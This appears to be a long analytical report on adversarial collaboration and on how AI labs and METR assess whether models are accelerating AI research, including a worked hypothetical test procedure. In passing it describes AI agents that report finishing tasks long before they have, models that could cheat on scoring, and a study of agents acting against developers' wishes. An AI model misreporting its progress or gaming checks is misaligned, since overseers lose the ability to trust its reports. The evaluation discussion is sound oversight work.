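A study published in June 2026 had a better outcome. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter in the Linda project, led it with members of two camps who had been arguing in a journal about minority salience. This is people's tendency to overestimate the percentage of minority faces in a display. The camps disagreed about whether people overestimate more when the minority in the display is also a minority in their own community.

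In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used language models to extract and organise each camp's claims and find the central disagreements. The models also drafted experiments, which the researchers refined into two preregistered studies. These varied the ethnicity of both the minority faces and the participants' communities, because some faces might stand out more than others regardless of the community. If the community matters, the same faces should produce a larger overestimate where that group is a minority than where it isn't.

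People exaggerated the share of minority faces, and they exaggerated more when the group was also a minority where they lived. When the two camps saw the results, their confidence in the key hypotheses converged. This is better evidence than the survey's that people changed their minds, because it concerns confidence in particular hypotheses and doesn't rely on what people remember about their opponents years later.

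The study by Mellers and colleagues doesn't show that the language models helped, or even that adversarial collaboration did, because it had no comparison group in which similar camps worked without AI or only read the results of someone else's experiment. Mellers and colleagues acknowledge this and present the study as an illustration. The models may have made the process seem fairer, since neither camp had written the first draft, but testing that would also require a comparison.

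The consciousness project and the minority study differ in many ways, so nobody can say for certain why only one brought the sides together. The most likely reason is that the minority study's question was narrower. Its camps disagreed about whether one number would be larger under one condition, and an experiment could measure that number directly. Tononi and Dehaene disagree about what consciousness is, and their experiment could test only a few of their theories' predictions about particular brain areas.

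### Collaborations between programs

The AI system mentioned earlier also automates the opponents. *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* reports a test in April 2026 on three theories of how people sort things into categories. In GCM, people compare a new item with examples they remember. In RULEX, they learn a simple rule and memorise the exceptions, and in SUSTAIN, they group similar items into clusters.

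The researchers used one theory at a time to generate artificial answers, and made the task harder by replacing up to 40% of them with random ones. With no random answers, the system always identified the right theory. It identified GCM at every noise level, and was highly reliable at identifying SUSTAIN except at the highest level. But it could no longer identify RULEX once more than 10% of the answers were random, and at higher levels it tended to favour a wrong theory.

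The researchers suspect that the program that turns theories into testable models is better at writing models in the style of GCM and SUSTAIN than other kinds. This would be a serious fault in an arbiter, since one side could lose only because the system is worse at turning that side's theory into a model. The two sides in a dispute about an AI model could check for this fault in the same way, by giving the system one set of made-up results in which the first side is right and another in which the second side is right.

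One of the three theories was always true in the simulation, so it doesn't show that the system works on people's real answers, which may not fit any of the theories. The simulation also can't show whether human opponents would accept the verdict, because the agents had no reputations to protect and nobody had to change their mind.

### Is there ever a decisive experiment?

The most basic objection to adversarial collaboration is that no experiment can test a theory in isolation. A prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions, such as that the electrodes are in the right place, and an advocate can blame a failed prediction on one of those assumptions instead of the theory. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, said of the consciousness project that "no single experiment would decisively refute either theory" (quoted by ZME Science).

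A failure can still count heavily against a theory if people already trusted the assumption. Suppose an advocate gives the theory a probability of 0.8 and the assumption a probability of *a*, independently. To keep things simple, suppose also that the prediction succeeds if both are true and fails otherwise. After a failure, the probability of the theory is

0.8 × (1 − *a*) / (1 − 0.8*a*).

If *a* is 0.9, the advocate's confidence should fall from 0.8 to about 0.29. If *a* is 0.5, it should fall to about 0.67. An advocate who wrote down 0.9 before the experiment can't dismiss the failure afterward by saying that the assumption was always doubtful. When people test an AI model, the assumption might be that the prompt and scaffold bring out its best performance, and the advocate should state before the first run how likely that is.

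The two sides can also test the assumption, as the consortium did when it checked that its method could detect a double burst elsewhere in the brain. They could first run the same set-up on easier tasks that everyone agrees the AI model can do. If the model fails those too, the problem is probably the set-up.

Adversarial collaboration works less well when the theories are about different things. The psychologist Olivia Carter told Quanta Magazine that the two theories of consciousness were "testing totally different things", since one is about the content of experience and the other more about memory and attention. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from the Intrepid project, notes that in such cases some theories need extra assumptions to produce any prediction, so their advocates have little confidence in it, and the experiment everyone can agree on may test only a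 peripheral part of each theory. Choosing a smaller dispute is sometimes the best response.

Others object that the adversaries won't change their minds whatever the results. The survey and the consciousness project both suggest that this is mostly true, but the adversaries may not be the people who need persuading. Seth told The New York Times that the best one can hope for is that "other people may change their minds". In a lab, those other people include whoever decides whether to release the model.

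### Slow work among friendly people

The consciousness project took 85 months from the first workshop to publication. Peer review took the last 22 months, and the pandemic closed laboratories early on. An AI lab could skip peer review for an internal report and wouldn't need to recruit hospital patients. The hours of arguing over methods are harder to avoid. Some participants told Isch and colleagues that this effort was worthwhile because everyone had agreed on what a good project looked like before there were results to argue about. A lab with a release date might still decide that it doesn't have the time.

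In Clark and Ferguson's *Adversarial Collaborations*, a published exchange with Lee Jussim, the psychologist Chris Ferguson raises a different worry. He says his own projects worked best among people who like each other and don't mind being wrong. In many fields, opponents have spent years trying to destroy each other's work, and he doubts they would want to spend several more working together. Jussim largely agrees but considers this a practical difficulty, not an argument against the method.

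Jussim also describes a case where a friendly group got a result that nobody wanted or expected. He and a colleague doubted a well-known finding that science faculty are biased against female job applicants. Two others thought it was more likely to hold up, though probably in a weaker form. When the four repeated the study with much larger samples, they found a bias against men. So adversarial collaborations don't always end in a compromise, even when the participants get on well.

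Institutions could bring in people who wouldn't volunteer. *Keep your enemies close* recommends making adversarial collaboration part of journals' peer review, because researchers are often reluctant at first. If a theory's main advocate refuses, Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting less prominent supporters, who have less to lose. A lab could do either more easily than a journal, because it employs most of the people involved. But it would have to make sure that neither losing nor winning an argument with a senior colleague harmed their careers.

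### What a lab could expect to get

If a lab ran one of these projects on a well-defined claim, the most likely result would be a narrower disagreement. The two sides might start by arguing over whether a model can do a junior researcher's job, and end by agreeing that it can run a specified experiment but not choose one. They would probably also have a better test than either would have designed alone, and logs that both accept as genuine. The lab could use these results even if neither side conceded anything.

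A lab shouldn't count on a public admission of defeat or a verdict on a term as broad as "reasoning". It also shouldn't expect critics outside the company to accept the result, since they didn't help choose the test and can still say it was the wrong one. Inviting the most persistent critic to join at the start might help, but Lau's case shows that a workshop invitation isn't enough if the experiment then leaves out the critic's position.

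A mixed result is likely enough that the lab should plan for it. The consortium could publish its scorecard and leave readers to decide, but a lab has to choose whether to release the model, delay it or add safeguards. Whoever decides should write down beforehand what they will do if each side is partly right.

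## How AI labs judge their models' abilities now, and who checks them

Somebody has to decide what a mixed result means under a lab's own rules before the lab can act on it. Anthropic has had to do this repeatedly for the claim that its models can do its researchers' work or greatly speed it up. The dispute over this claim is unusually well documented because Anthropic published its reasoning and let METR examine much of the evidence behind it.

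### A threshold that kept changing

Anthropic sets its capability thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public document about the safeguards it will add as its models become more dangerous. In 2025 one threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and another was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress.

In a February 2026 risk report covering its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic defended a broader claim, that the model was not at or very close to the point of fully automating the activities needed for research "in key domains". Anthropic used AI research as a proxy for the other domains because it understands that field best. If it became less confident in the claim, it would have to make its risk reports more comprehensive.

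The policy changed again in July. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the new threshold as two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that the cause is plausibly AI automating the research, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs.

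The July version is much easier to test than a claim about replacing researchers, because it contains a number. Like the earlier acceleration threshold, it also covers dangers that could arise before full automation. If AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction, progress could speed up enormously before any model fully replaced a researcher. But if two people had made opposing forecasts in 2025 about replacing an entry-level researcher, the company would have been asking a different question a year later.

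### Asking sixteen members of staff

Anthropic could no longer rely on its tests of autonomous research, because its models were scoring near the top of most of them. It judged Opus 4.6's abilities in this area mainly by surveying 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the survey in detail.

The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Five people initially chose a different one. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had had an easier or different threshold in mind, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

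That wasn't accurate. One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted this person as a "no" because they were "clearly answering something different". METR more carefully reported that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one hadn't answered.

The answer options were a bigger problem. If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance, they would all have ticked "unlikely", and Anthropic would have had a unanimous survey despite a serious risk. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

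METR also criticised the follow-up because people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even a neutral follow-up could only have lowered the number of worrying answers, because nobody went back to the 11 who chose "unlikely", some of whom might also have misread the question.

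The survey's wording suggested the same thing. Its title included "ASL 4", Anthropic's name for a stricter set of safeguards, and it described staff's answers as a main input to ruling that level in or out. The key table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use with no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed. Most of the outside evidence didn't exist when Anthropic released the model on February 5. METR began its review a month later and published it on May 8 (METR, 2026), too late to affect the release.

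The review got results. METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the missing answer and to add the omitted word "modest" to the risk report's description of the scaffold improvements. METR published both its original review and an updated one, so anyone can see what Anthropic had got wrong.

### Claims of very large gains

Anthropic has also asked its staff how much faster AI makes them. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, the heaviest users reported a median speedup of two times and a mean of more than three times. Hjalmar Wijk, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that if these figures were right, even the most aggressive forecasts of AI progress had been too cautious. In comments reposted in *wunan's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, Wijk said he suspected the figures were inflated.

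In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and many readers thought the company was claiming a fourfold gain in productivity. One participant in a LessWrong discussion, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more*, estimated, with low confidence, that the real speed-up in people's work was about 1.55 times. They also noted that AI company employees have a long history of reporting that their next model changes everything.

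There are good reasons to distrust such reports. In METR's trial of early-2025 tools, programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the earlier result.

Counting output avoids the problem of self-reports but can exaggerate productivity gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before. Anthropic adds that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain, since it measures quantity and not quality.

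METR (2026) worked out how such a figure could translate into a gain for researchers, who do more than write code. If *β* is the share of their time that went on coding before AI, *g* is how many times faster AI makes an hour of coding, and *σ* is how easily extra code can substitute for other work, the gain is

U = [*β* *g*^(*σ* − 1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*σ* − 1)).

The formula assumes that people divide their time optimally both before and after they get AI. As *σ* approaches 1, they keep dividing it as before, all the extra code comes from faster coding, and the gain becomes 8^*β*. A researcher who used to spend 30% of their time coding would be about 1.9 times as productive, and one who used to spend half would be about 2.8 times. Both figures also assume that the new code is as useful as the old.

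Even a true gain of this size wouldn't speed up research by the same factor, because researchers also have to wait for computing time. The median user of Opus 4.5 claimed a twofold gain. Nine months later, in August 2026, Anthropic had much stronger models and said that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed (Benzinga, 2026). Both statements can be true, but a lab shouldn't use individual users' estimates of their own gains to measure how much faster its research is progressing.

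### Measuring the pace of progress

The July threshold is about how quickly models improve, so Anthropic and METR now look at the trend in test scores. The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, it made an early estimate of how much the trend had steepened. The answer can depend heavily on which model the analyst treats as the start of the new trend. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an online analysis, compares two choices. If the new trend started with Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. If it started with Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The second estimate depends on a jump between two models released only two months apart, so one unusually good model could have produced most of it.

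METR then studied the question from inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked there from August 12 to October 29. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

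METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

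METR also tried other reasonable ways of doing the analysis, much as in a multiverse analysis, and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval, so the choice of method matters at least as much here as noise in the data. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

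Inside access seems to have changed the conclusion about whether AI progress is accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who saw only the public models could have explained the apparent acceleration as a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no other change in pace, but that scores from unreleased models rule this out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

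According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. But most of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

| Figure | What it measures |
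|---|---|
| 2× (median), over 3× (mean) | How much heavy users of Opus 4.5 thought it helped them |
| 8× | Lines of code per engineer per day |
| Under 2× (August 2026) | Anthropic's public estimate of how much AI speeds up its research |
| 1.9× (November 2026) | METR's estimate of growth on the index, compared with an earlier period |

### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

The same week that METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the redacted version, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

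METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

What Anthropic told the public in August also differed from what it told METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR was right, because readers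 of the public report couldn't have known how close the estimate was to the threshold.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long reviews of most major model releases, makes the harshest case against Anthropic. The company released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, two versions of the same model, four days after METR's assessment and decided that they didn't trigger the threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz (2026) objects to that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, under a heading that accuses Anthropic of gaslighting its readers. Mowshowitz also complains more broadly that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes", but thinks most of its decisions are good. On biological weapons, Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below the next threshold but wants to know what score would have put it above.

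Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had been sceptical of large speed-ups. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's main estimate is well above that, but some of its alternative analyses aren't. A sceptic could defend the lower range by arguing for one of those analyses, but would have a much stronger case if they had named it before seeing the results.

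Some evidence also supports Anthropic's position. METR's figure of 1.9 is below 2, and the estimate using every developer's models is far below 2. METR's conclusion covers well-specified tasks, whereas the threshold refers to overall progress. When Anthropic released the previous version, Mythos 5.1, it wrote that the model's effect on its research was in line with current trends. In its summary on Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, although it considered the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable answers.

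Part of the disagreement may come from two different comparisons. METR compared the pace of progress now with the pace before October 2025. In August, Anthropic compared the pace of its research with what it would be without AI. Suppose progress is twice as fast as it was, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI makes it 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast. Anthropic could then be improving its models twice as fast as before and still be right that AI hasn't doubled the speed of its research.

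The July wording is unclear about which comparison counts. The company has crossed the threshold if it is enough that progress has doubled and AI is plausibly the main cause, but not if AI has to account for the whole doubling. Anthropic and its critics could have resolved this in July by each writing down how they would classify a few hypothetical results, including this one.

### What METR's shorter checks can confirm

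Between longer projects, METR runs quick checks on new Anthropic models before release. These checks are useful, but readers can easily conclude too much from them.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before. METR concluded from these results and a little information from Anthropic that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It said a more confident judgement would need more time, more tests and more information from the company.

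In September, METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 mainly from material that Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, questionnaire answers and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few of its own tests over ten working days. Anthropic then wrote in the model's system card, the document that describes a new model's tests and risks, that external testing by METR had produced findings consistent with Anthropic's own view. That statement is true, but it gives Anthropic's view less support than it seems to, because if Anthropic's scores were misleading, they would probably have misled METR in the same way.

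METR doesn't certify that Anthropic has followed its own policy either. In its summary on Opus 5.5, METR (2026) says it gathered evidence about the model's effect on AI research but didn't aim to verify compliance with any specific threshold. METR drafted all three of its autumn summaries, Anthropic could edit them, and METR approved the final text.

The Mythos 5.2 summary also dates from September 23, before METR had finished its much deeper assessment. Anthropic launched the model on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports, among other results, that the model turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check in 30 hours. This fits METR's view that the model is much better at tasks with verifiable answers, but it is little evidence about whether the model can choose which research is worth doing.

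### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published similar policies with different thresholds. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, or if, for several months running, it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. An internal group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

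The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels for AI research. One applies when people have used a model to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. The other applies when a model can fully automate the work of any team at Google that focuses on improving AI, at a similar cost. The company runs early warning tests that should raise an alert before a model reaches either level.

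The three companies could therefore reach different decisions from the same evidence. A doubling in the pace of progress would be right at Anthropic's threshold, far below OpenAI's fivefold threshold, and probably "substantially" faster by Google DeepMind's standard. At all three, the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold work for the company or sit on its board.

Labs have also placed conditions on outside checks. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its text. METR found that the model was a low-risk improvement. It may well have been right, but readers couldn't know whether OpenAI would have approved a worse verdict.

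METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from a pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, examines the risk that AI agents working inside those companies could act against their developers' wishes. The pilot made it easier to compare companies, because an evaluator that asks every lab the same questions can notice when one gives an unusually thin answer.

### What is missing

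Compared with an adversarial collaboration, the exchange between Anthropic and METR has some important parts and lacks others.

| Element | METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Access to the evidence | Extensive in the November assessment, limited in the quick checks |
| Written reasoning from both sides | Yes, and METR grades Anthropic's main claims one by one |
| An agreed question | Partly, since METR estimated a growth rate and Anthropic decides whether it meets the threshold |
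| Predictions from both sides | Apparently none that anyone published beforehand |
| Agreement on what each result would mean | No |
| A neutral holder of the data | No, Anthropic keeps the data and decides what to release |
| One report with both views | No, each side writes its own |

Of the missing elements, predictions would probably be the easiest to add. Anthropic already makes some, and the material it showed METR included forecasts of a future model's scores. If Anthropic, METR and a critic such as Greenblatt had each registered an estimate in August, along with the method they would use to calculate it, the November figures would have shown whose view of AI research was more accurate. Instead, people argued afterwards about who should have been surprised.

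### Who gets to see and publish what

The terms of access improved considerably during 2026. Anthropic could veto publication of the February review. It didn't, and it made no redactions, but METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

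The comparison with banks is only partly right, because the law requires banks to let their examiners in, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. In a dispute about a release, the delay could matter more than the redactions, because a report that arrives after the launch can't affect the decision to release. An agreement could set a maximum delay and let the assessor announce at once that a report exists.

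Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public from METR's November assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its own conclusions depended on it. METR was also free to share its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

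That is a serious reason, and people who worry about AI progress should find it persuasive, because a report that revealed how Anthropic had doubled its pace might help its competitors do the same. But withholding the details also means that outsiders have to trust METR. Mowshowitz reads the report as implying that the unpublished case for acceleration is stronger than the published one, and he supports a call for Congress to subpoena the full version.

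METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to put it together. Independent teams tend to interpret such evidence differently, and redaction means that very few people can read it. Anthropic could ease the problem without publishing the evidence by letting a second outside team analyze it separately from METR, under the same confidentiality terms. The public would then learn whether the two teams had reached the same estimate.

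### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An adversarial collaboration inside a lab also needs employees who are willing to argue with their employer. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

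OpenAI called the three researchers' conduct a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how they had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

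Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and the two overlap, since someone could break a rule about sensitive information while doing what they believed was their job with an outside evaluator. A company that shares secrets with evaluators needs such rules, because without them it will stop sharing.

The effect on other employees may be the same whoever was right. A researcher thinking of taking the sceptic's side in a dispute now has to consider that they could lose their job for messaging an outside evaluator. Employees who stay silent also distort the evidence, because a staff survey is only useful if people feel free to give unwelcome answers. OpenAI's new assessors, including METR, started about five weeks later and will rely on employees to tell them where to look.

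A lab could reduce this risk by agreeing in writing, before a dispute starts, what each participant may show the arbiter and through which channel. Anyone who follows the agreement should then be safe from discipline for what they share. The arbiter would keep a copy of everything sent, which would also protect the company if somebody leaked.

Rank causes subtler problems. Anthropic's follow-up messages in the Opus 4.6 survey may have been friendly, but an employee who has just given an answer that is inconvenient for the company knows it would prefer a different one. An outside arbiter could collect the answers anonymously and send any follow-up questions to everyone. If one side of a dispute includes the other side's manager, the lab should choose different people.

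### Money on both sides of the question

A lab can have commercial reasons to play its models' abilities down or up. A company that admits its models have crossed a threshold may face extra safeguards, reviews and delays, so it has a reason to find that they haven't. But a company that is selling shares benefits if investors believe its AI is building better AI. Employees who own shares have the same mixed motives. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was meanwhile calling on the industry to slow down for fear of AI building AI. Evidence of acceleration supports that argument too.

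Because the company has incentives both to overstate and to understate its models' abilities, an outsider can't correct for bias just by adjusting its estimate up or down. The statement in the S-1 carries some extra weight, since a company can be liable for misleading investors. But "may imminently meet" is compatible with almost any belief about whether the company has already crossed the threshold.

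Evaluators also have interests. METR took no money from Anthropic, which removes the most obvious one, but it can't do this work without access, and a lab might give it less after a harsh report. Judging by its reviews so far, METR doesn't seem afraid of this. It called Anthropic's February evidence inadequate in a review that Anthropic could still have vetoed at the time.

### Who could be the arbiter

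METR would be a poor arbiter for this dispute, even though its skills and existing access to both companies make it the natural candidate. It has published its own estimate of the acceleration and said that Anthropic may have crossed its early warning threshold, and one of its employees argues publicly that the company has crossed the main one. Anthropic could fairly object that METR had already taken a side. METR would fit better as one of the two parties, or as the arbiter of a question it has not commented on.

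Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can request an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it hadn't done so for the August report, and METR's review of that report came out of its separate work at the company. The Trust could appoint the arbiter so that the managers whose decision was in question wouldn't have to. But it is part of Anthropic's structure, so critics might not consider it neutral.

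A government institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, would depend less on the lab's goodwill. But governments have their own stake in the answer, and a lab may hesitate to give a state agency its most sensitive research data. An academic statistician with no ties to the company could hold the predictions and run an agreed analysis, but might not notice if a model had a bad scaffold.

The two sides could combine these in a panel of three, as commercial arbitration often does. Each side names one member, and those two choose the third, who holds the data and has the deciding vote. The lab would have to give all three the access it now gives METR. The lab could still redact the published report, but the panel, having seen everything, would decide whether the public version described the result fairly. In August, such a panel could have asked Anthropic to write "roughly two".

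## A full procedure for one lab dispute, worked through

A panel or arbiter with that much access could also run a capability test from start to finish, as in the case below. The lab, its staff, the dates and the results are invented, but the figures from named sources are real.

Two teams disagree about whether the lab's new model can complete research engineering tasks that take an employee a week, such as making a training program run faster or rebuilding an experiment from a paper. The proponents expect it to finish 60% of them, and the sceptics expect 25%. The lab has promised stronger safeguards for any model that can finish more than 40%.

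Real labs make similar claims. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company now has an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Both teams have evidence. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put this at up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, and found that it doubles about every 3.6 months. On that trend, a model two months ahead of the public ones would reach 40 hours. The sceptics can cite *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which calculates that benchmarks imply horizons 33 times as long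 as those in OpenAI's data on its own work, and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Some of that gap may come from Naam's conversion of benchmark scores into horizons.

| Date (2027) | Stage | Deliverable |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Claim and arbiter | A signed page with the claim, the scoring rule and what the lab will do with each result |
| 11–22 January | Tasks and elicitation | 40 sealed tasks from the arbiter, one finished set-up from each team |
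| 22 January | Predictions | A sealed forecast from each team |
| 25–29 January | Runs | Complete logs of 40 attempts |
| 1–5 February | Scoring | A pass or fail for each task, with reasons |
| 8–10 February | Blinded analysis | Five separate counts |
| 11–22 February | Extra studies | One from each team |
| 26 February | Joint report | Agreed findings, and a section for remaining disagreement |

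This schedule takes 46 days. METR's summary of its checks is dated 47 days before Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2, so a schedule like this could only just fit into a real release.

### Agreeing on the claim

The teams sign this sentence: "Given a task that took an employee 30 to 50 working hours, the model delivers work that meets every essential requirement, in one attempt, within 24 hours and without human help." They choose as arbiter an outside evaluator that has published nothing on the question. The lab gives both teams written permission to show the arbiter anything connected with the test.

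The teams need a rule for what counts as "without human help". *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a real run in which an AI agent wrote a research paper. The human operator was there only to fix operational problems, yet sent the agent 57 messages. The teams therefore agree that the arbiter's staff may restart a broken server but may not tell the model anything about its work.

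They also agree that the run ends when the model reports that it has finished. The test software in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks such reports and makes the model continue if they are wrong. That is a reasonable way to measure progress, but it gives the model information an employee working alone wouldn't have. Li and colleagues found that the fastest models often reported finishing long before they had.

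### Finding 40 tasks that nobody has practised

The arbiter draws 40 week-long tasks at random from work that employees finished after the model's training data ended, leaving out anything either team worked on, because nobody could write 40 good tasks of that length in a fortnight. The lab's records show roughly how long each job took. Benchmarks often lack this information. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only five of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more had measured human times. Measuring the times by having two people repeat each of the 40 forty-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours.

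Random selection matters because the mix of tasks can decide the result. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (the running of finished models). At those rates, agents would score about 60% on a test with 26 checks and 14 coding tasks but 25% on a test with only coding tasks, so both teams' predictions could be right about the same model.

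The records leave out jobs that employees abandoned, which may make the sample too easy. METR (2026) also left failed human attempts out of its time estimates, because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took those failures into account, which raised the models' horizons by between 28% and 47%. In the invented case, the claim covers only tasks that an employee finished, and both teams accept that limit.

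The arbiter must then check that each task can be scored fairly. When METR revised its original 170 tasks for *Time Horizon 1.1*, it removed 15 and changed the definitions of 40 others, generally because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. At the same rate, 32%, about 13 of the arbiter's 40 tasks would need repair or replacement.

Li and colleagues required every task to have a reference solution that earned full marks, and had a separate model check whether the instructions matched the grader. The arbiter does the same, using the employee's finished work as the reference, so nobody can later say that a task was impossible. The arbiter doesn't ask a model to invent tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff saw no use in any of the evaluations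 that AI models designed for them.

### Equal effort and sealed predictions

Each team gets 80 working hours, $20,000 of computing and the same ten practice tasks to build the best set-up it can. The arbiter then runs the real test using only the set-up that did better on the practice tasks.

Ten pass-or-fail results would give little evidence about which set-up is better, so at this stage the arbiter gives partial credit, which reveals differences that pass-or-fail scoring misses. On 30 of Li and colleagues' tasks, the same work scored an average of 0.221 under pass-or-fail scoring and 0.653 with credit for progress. The final verdict still has to be pass or fail, because the claim is about finished tasks.

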